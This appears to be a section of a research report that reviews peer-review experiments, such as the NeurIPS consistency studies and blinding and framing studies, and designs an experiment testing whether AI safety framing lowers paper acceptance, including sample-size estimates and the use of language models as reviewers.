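*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits an experiment on how much decisions vary when the paper stays the same. As programme chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of submissions to two committees that worked independently. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%.

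*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version of the experiment, run in 2021. The committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. In both years, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

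The 2021 procedure is a good model. The chairs assigned each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random between two copies of the paper. Neither committee knew that a second copy existed. Authors learned of it just before they saw their reviews, and the chairs asked them to respond to each set independently. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it and neither had found a fatal flaw. This rule added 92 papers to the programme, and the experiment increased the reviewing workload by about 10%.

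These experiments measure how much decisions depend on chance. They wouldn't detect a dislike of safety papers that all reviewers shared, because it would affect both committees equally. Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistent decisions can be consistently wrong, and that some variation in decisions may keep a type of paper from being rejected everywhere. The 2021 experiment also included very few safety papers, perhaps six if they made up the same share of the experiment's papers as of that year's acceptances.

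### Changing what reviewers know

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment on whether seeing authors' names affects reviewers' recommendations. Its statistics were criticised in the earlier discussion of noisy scores. Nearly all of the 500 papers had two reviewers who could see the names and two blinded reviewers who could not. Among papers that the blinded reviewers rated equally, the other reviewers' odds of recommending acceptance were 1.63 times as high if the paper had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it had an author from a top university and 2.10 times as high if it had one from a top company.

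Noise in the second pair's ratings could explain part of this, and so could the way reviewers bid for papers before the conference assigned them. Reviewers who could see authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured those from top universities and companies. Stelmakh and colleagues show that this kind of bidding can make a test detect bias where none exists. The same could happen in a safety experiment if only people who already care about AI risk bid for a paper with "catastrophic" in its title, because the safety version would then get friendlier reviewers.

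In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) gave every reviewer the same paper, so they did not need to measure its quality. A Nobel laureate in economics and a little-known researcher had co-written it, and a finance journal invited 3,299 people to review it. Some reviewers received an invitation that named no author, then a manuscript that named one author or neither.

| Author shown on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection |
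|---|---|---|
| Little-known researcher | 101 | 65% |
| None | 110 | 48% |
| Nobel laureate | 102 | 23% |

Other invitations included a name. Among those that received a reply, people accepted 38.5% of the ones naming the laureate and 28.5% of the ones naming the little-known researcher. Reviewers who accepted after seeing the little-known name were more lenient than those who had seen no name, which partly hid the penalty for being little known. An invitation to review a safety paper should therefore not reveal the paper's framing.

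The weakness of this design is that it used only one paper. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear how far the result applies to other papers or fields. A tester who used a single safety paper could not tell whether reviewers disliked safety research or something specific to that paper, such as a clumsy introduction.

In *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020), 133 reviewers, mostly master's and doctoral students, each reviewed one of 19 papers. A checklist on the first page told a random half of the reviewers that NeurIPS had rejected the paper. These reviewers scored papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the others did (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30 points lower). The two versions of each paper differed only in this small detail, so the study is probably the best model for an experiment on safety framing. But experienced reviewers may react differently from these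 novices.

The same paper describes a 1977 experiment by Mahoney that changed more of the content. Reviewers all read about the same procedure, but the results either supported or contradicted their own theoretical views. They were much harsher when the results contradicted their views. A similar study could test whether reviewers demand stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. It would need invented results, so it could not use real submissions.

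### Changing who reviews

In 2023, the language-processing conference ACL tried to fix a shortage of suitable reviewers for some kinds of work, similar to the one MacKinlay and Riedel describe. According to *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023), authors stated their paper's type of contribution, such as an engineering experiment, a theory or a position paper, and reviewers stated which types they wanted to review. About 85% of reviews came from someone interested in the paper's type.

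Less common types of work did well. The conference accepted 46.7% of papers with engineering experiments, 51.8% of interpretability papers, 53.5% of position papers and 56.9% of theory papers. These figures include papers accepted to Findings, a companion publication for sound papers that miss the main conference. The figure for position papers is based on only about 99 papers, so it could be off by ten points either way by chance.

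The chairs tried to match reviewers to every paper, so there was no randomly assigned group with ordinary reviewers for comparison. They say they cannot tell how far matching explains the success of papers on efficient methods, because interest in that subject was also growing. According to a summary from ACL (2023), reviewers matched by contribution type edited their reviews or posted in discussions more often. This suggests that matching may make reviewers more engaged, but engaged reviewers are not necessarily more favourable.

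A conference could test matching by choosing at random which safety papers get reviewers with safety experience. Such reviewers may be more generous to every paper, so both kinds of reviewer should also judge papers on other subjects. Suppose safety papers average 5.0 from safety researchers and 4.4 from outsiders, while other papers average 4.7 and 4.5. The effect specific to safety papers is

(5.0 − 4.4) − (4.7 − 4.5) = 0.4 points

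This would show that the choice of reviewer matters, but it wouldn't show which group is right. Outsiders may undervalue the work, or safety researchers may be too easily impressed by it. Xu and colleagues did not estimate the effect of reviewer assignment in their study of ICLR topics, so even this partial answer would be new.

### An experiment on safety framing

The following experiment would test whether a paper does worse when it presents itself as safety research. It could run at a conference such as NeurIPS, which in 2021 showed submissions only to the people handling them. ICLR would be a poor choice because anyone browsing its public submissions could find both versions of a paper.

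**Materials.** The tester looks for papers that authors could honestly introduce in two ways. For example, a method for checking whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer could be presented as a way to help engineers find errors or to help people catch a deceptive system. The authors prepare both versions, changing only the title, abstract, keywords and introduction.

A rewritten introduction may fit the paper less well than the original, so half the papers should start out as safety papers and half as ordinary ones. That way, awkward rewriting affects both framings. Before the experiment, independent readers check that the two versions are equally clear, make equally strong claims about the results, and differ in how much they seem to be about safety. The authors also agree not to post the paper online until the reviews are in, because a reviewer could find the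 original.

This restricts the experiment to papers that work under either framing. A proof about when an AI system would resist being switched off, for example, can't be presented honestly without mentioning safety. The experiment therefore can't include the conceptual work that MacKinlay and Riedel are most concerned about.

Reviewers bid on a short, neutral description of each paper that fits both versions. The conference then chooses six reviewers and two area chairs for each paper, and a computer randomly gives half of them the safety version. Choosing reviewers before assigning versions prevents the framing from affecting who reviews the paper. Nobody handles both versions, and each reviewer gets at most one or two experimental papers among their usual ones, which makes the purpose harder to guess.

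The main outcome is whether each committee recommends acceptance. The tester also records the scores before authors reply, because authors may not treat both versions equally. For 50 papers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, authors commented only on the copy with the higher average score. Separate ratings for soundness and contribution would help show what reviewers object to. After submitting a review, each reviewer answers a question about the paper's main motivation, which shows whether they noticed the framing.

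Authors must consent in advance, since they have to write two versions and their paper's acceptance is at stake. Reviewers need to know that they are in a study, but telling them its subject would probably change how they behave. Before reviewers opened the manuscript, Huber and colleagues told them that their report would be part of a scientific study but did not describe the design, and 81% agreed to continue. The conference abstract *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers’ Willingness to Review* states that everyone who submitted a report received an explanation afterwards. A safety experiment could do the same, after approval from an ethics board.

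Tomkins and colleagues adopted two stricter rules. They would not lie to participants, and being in the experiment would not change a paper's chance of acceptance. They decided against sending papers through two parallel processes, partly because they saw no way to combine the decisions without breaking the second rule. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee did, which protects authors from harm but gives them an extra chance. A conference would have to decide whether that advantage is acceptable.

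The tester publishes the analysis plan before the first review arrives. As in a matched comparison, the test uses only the split decisions, where one version is accepted and the other is rejected. If framing has no effect, each version should be the accepted one in about half of these cases. The tester doesn't need to estimate the paper's quality, because both versions contain the same research.

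The tester can analyse scores with the method from the resubmission experiment. For each paper, a computer calculates the difference between the two versions' average scores, then averages these differences across papers. It then shuffles the version labels among each paper's reviewers and recalculates the average, repeating this 10,000 times. If only 2% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The tester should also compare how many reviewers of each version failed to finish. If people who dislike safety research abandon the safety version, its remaining scores will be misleadingly high.

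**Sample size.** The number of papers needed depends on how often the committees disagree and on how small an effect the tester wants to detect. With the usual 80% power and 5% threshold, it is approximately

paired papers = 2.8² × s ÷ d²

where s is the share of pairs with split decisions and d is the difference in acceptance rate. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that s is about a quarter. To detect a five-point difference, the tester needs 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05², or about 780 papers, each in two versions. About 195 pairs would have split decisions. If the safety framing lowers acceptance by five points, the ordinary version should win about 117 of these and the safety version 78.

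| Difference in acceptance rate | Paired papers needed |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 2,180 |
| 5 points | 780 |
| 10 points | 200 |

For a conference the size of NeurIPS, 780 extra copies would add only about 4% to the number of papers under review. Finding enough authors would be harder. Half the papers, 390, would be safety papers. If safety papers make up 6% of submissions, NeurIPS received about 1,300 in 2025, so the experiment would need 30% of them. Many of the rest could not honestly be framed as ordinary machine learning papers.

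### A smaller experiment using scores

Scores contain more information than decisions, so an experiment that compares them needs fewer papers. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, Cortes and Lawrence divided the variation in individual scores into three parts: 1.28 for quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for some reviewers being generally stricter than others, and 1.27 for personal opinions of particular papers. The first part cancels out when two groups review the same research. With k reviews of each version, detecting a difference of δ points in the mean score takes

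paired papers = 2.8² × 2 × (0.24 + 1.27) ÷ (k × δ²)

If scores follow a bell curve and a conference accepts the top 28%, a five-percentage-point fall in acceptance corresponds to a drop of about 0.2 points in the average score. To detect this with three reviews per version, the tester would need about 200 papers and 1,200 reviews. Comparing decisions instead of scores would take about 4,700 reviews.

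For this version, the tester could recruit reviewers for a mock conference instead of using a real one, as Stelmakh and colleagues did in the resubmission experiment. They offered participants who wrote good reviews a place among ICML's reviewers, which gave them a reason to take the task seriously. They also removed the scores before deciding whom to invite, so a harsh score caused by the experiment could not directly keep anyone from being invited. Of the people who received a paper, 72% returned a review. At that rate, 1,200 reviews would require about 560 people with three papers each.

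A pilot with 40 papers and 240 reviews could detect a difference of about 0.44 points in review score, or roughly 11 percentage points in acceptance rate. It could find an effect as large as the one for resubmissions, but a null result would not rule out a serious disadvantage for safety papers.

An even cheaper pilot could use only abstracts. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* describes a survey in which the same people rated research abstracts on two occasions, with the stated source switched between a high-income and a low-income country. The paper reports that switching the country changed ratings of relevance by 4.5 points out of 100 but ratings of the evidence by only 1.35, which could be chance. Safety framing might also affect how important a paper seems more than how sound it seems. But people who rate only abstracts can't check whether the experiments support the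 claims, which is a large part of a reviewer's job.

Mock reviews also leave out area chairs. To study them, a tester could adapt a hypothetical experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, in which area chairs receive papers that already have reviews, with randomly assigned author details. The tester would randomly assign versions with or without safety framing instead. Both versions would need identical reviews that don't mention the paper's motivation, so that a difference in the area chairs' decisions could not come from the reviewers.

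### What a framing penalty would mean

Suppose the safety versions score 0.3 points lower. The framing caused the difference, but reviewers may still have had a fair reason for the lower scores. An introduction about catastrophic risk may exaggerate what a small experiment can show, and a reviewer who dislikes exaggeration would mark down a paper on any topic for it.

A third version that makes an equally ambitious claim about a benefit, such as helping future AI systems cure diseases, can separate these explanations. If reviewers mark down both ambitious versions equally, they probably object to speculation. If they mark down only the safety version, they are applying a stricter standard to claims about danger. The former OpenAI researcher described this kind of unequal treatment in the company's internal reviews. Adding the third version to the experiment with 200 papers would bring the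 total to 1,800 reviews.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models can review papers for far less money than people can, and some researchers already use them to simulate peer review. *AgentReview* (2024) varied simulated reviewers' traits, such as knowledge and irresponsibility, and how area chairs made decisions. Its "inclusive" area chairs, who combined the reviews with their own judgement, made decisions closest to those in the baseline simulation.

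In an experiment on safety framing, models would be most useful for preparing the materials. Unlike a human reviewer, a model can review both versions of a paper without remembering the first. A tester could have a model do this many times for each of 500 papers, then read the pairs whose reviews differ unexpectedly. The tester might find that one introduction omits a key result or makes a stronger claim than the other. The tester could also change the title, abstract and introduction separately to see which affects the model's reviews most, then test only the most promising changes on people.

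But we can't infer how people would react to safety framing from how a model reacts. Developers train models to respond to dangerous subjects in particular ways, which could make the models unusually favourable or cautious towards safety papers. The model that Zhang and colleagues tested selected far more papers from ICLR's societal area than people did, which is evidence that models and people favour different topics.

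More simulated reviews would not solve this. Ten thousand reviews from one model give a precise estimate of how that model reacts, but they are not independent opinions. The model's instructions can also determine the result. A model told to play a reviewer who distrusts speculation will probably mark down speculative papers, but that provides little evidence of how common such reviewers are.

The tester could check whether a model is a useful substitute for human reviewers by having it review the same pairs of papers as the human participants. If the model predicts which papers people mark down for their safety framing, and by how much, it could help estimate the effect on similar papers. Reproducing a published result, such as the penalty for resubmissions, would be weaker evidence because the result may be in the model's training data.

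Models' reactions matter directly when reviewers use models to write reviews. ICML found in 2026 that some reviewers were doing this against the rules. If popular models favour or penalise safety framing, those reviews could bias real decisions even if the reviewers have no opinion about safety research.
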